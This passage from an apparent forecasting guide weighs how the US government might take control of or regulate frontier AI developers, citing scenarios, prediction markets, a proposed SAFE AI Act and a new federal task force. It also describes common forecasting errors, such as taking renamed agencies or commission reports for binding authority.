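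Participants who expected security control argued that national security would be the main reason for the project and that the Defense Department had the money. Others replied that military control might exclude the foreign researchers who work at leading companies, and that the Energy Department has more experience with large computers. The discussion changed few minds. When the organizers later classified their historical cases, a simple average gave a 77 percent chance of security control, but the participants had not seen that figure.

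Scenario writers have made stronger predictions. The workshop report cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, and the *AI 2027* scenario, in which the leading developer becomes a close partner of the government by 2027. Both assume that AI improves very quickly and that officials recognize its strategic value in time. The workshop participants thought that such rapid improvement could cause a slow-moving government to miss its chance to start a project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) explores how the Defense Production Act might let the president take over the supply of computing power, which could in practice ban frontier training outside a government project. Such a takeover would depend on a generous reading of the act.

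Traders also took a takeover seriously. On Kalshi, a real-money exchange, the price of a bet that the government would take operational control of an AI company or project before 2030 was 37 percent in March 2026 (PredictMarketCap) and 40 percent at some point after mid-April (Octagon AI). Only 419 contracts had changed hands by then, so a few traders could have set the price.

A takeover might also come gradually. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects anxious politicians and risk-averse intelligence officials to demand close oversight of the companies. *Soft Nationalization* argues that the government could achieve its security aims with little or no ownership. Regulation would then be hard to distinguish from a takeover. Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* lists permanent government liaisons with broad oversight powers among its tests for soft nationalization. The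 evaluators the SAFE AI Act would place inside companies might meet that test, although they would work for a civilian regulator.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, makes the most confident forecast of a civilian route. The day after the midterms, he predicted that a law requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models would pass in the first few months of 2027. His forecast assumes that about four Republican senators join the Democrats and that the defeat leads Trump to sign. If Hashim is right, Congress may choose the regulator before any disaster, which would make the hospital example's starting point wrong. The central forecast is more cautious because neither condition had been met by early December, and SAFE was the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor.

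### Common errors and how to spot them

Agencies are renamed more often than their powers change. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI now has its second new full name since it was the AI Safety Institute. Such changes have already complicated forecasting questions. A June 2025 ruling on Manifold's *If Trump wins, will the US AI Safety Institute receive an increase* said that CAISI's funding would count if it succeeded the institute. Manifold's *Will the U.S. create a new federal agency to regulate AI* set a stricter test, requiring a body with AI regulation as a major part of its mission and full-time employees who were not on loan, but it did not require legal power. An office that has the same staff, budget line and statutes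 the day after an announcement has only been renamed.

The first body to respond can look like the regulator because it makes the announcements. In October 2026 Trump put the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026), which reports to the president and the White House chief of staff (Xinhua, *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the task force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The test will come in January if a company misses the deadline. A fine or a court order under a statute would be evidence of binding authority, whereas a phone call or a critical statement would not.

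A commission's report can produce the same false confidence, since it names an agency and gets wide coverage. Yet none of the earlier disaster commissions got its main proposal enacted as written. A forecaster who raises an estimate when the report comes out should look for a sponsor, bill text and a scheduled committee vote. If none has appeared after a few months, the forecaster should lower the estimate again, unless a president or secretary can carry out the proposal alone.

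Reversal is the easiest error to miss, because it often happens after people have stopped watching. The hospital example is vulnerable to it because most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, according to Hashim and colleagues. If Trump signed it in September 2027, those parts would begin in March 2029, two months into a new presidency. The next administration could leave the top post empty, dismiss the evaluators or decline to issue orders, all without any change to the law. Vacancies, falling staff numbers and a long gap since the last enforcement action would show this well before Congress abolished anything.
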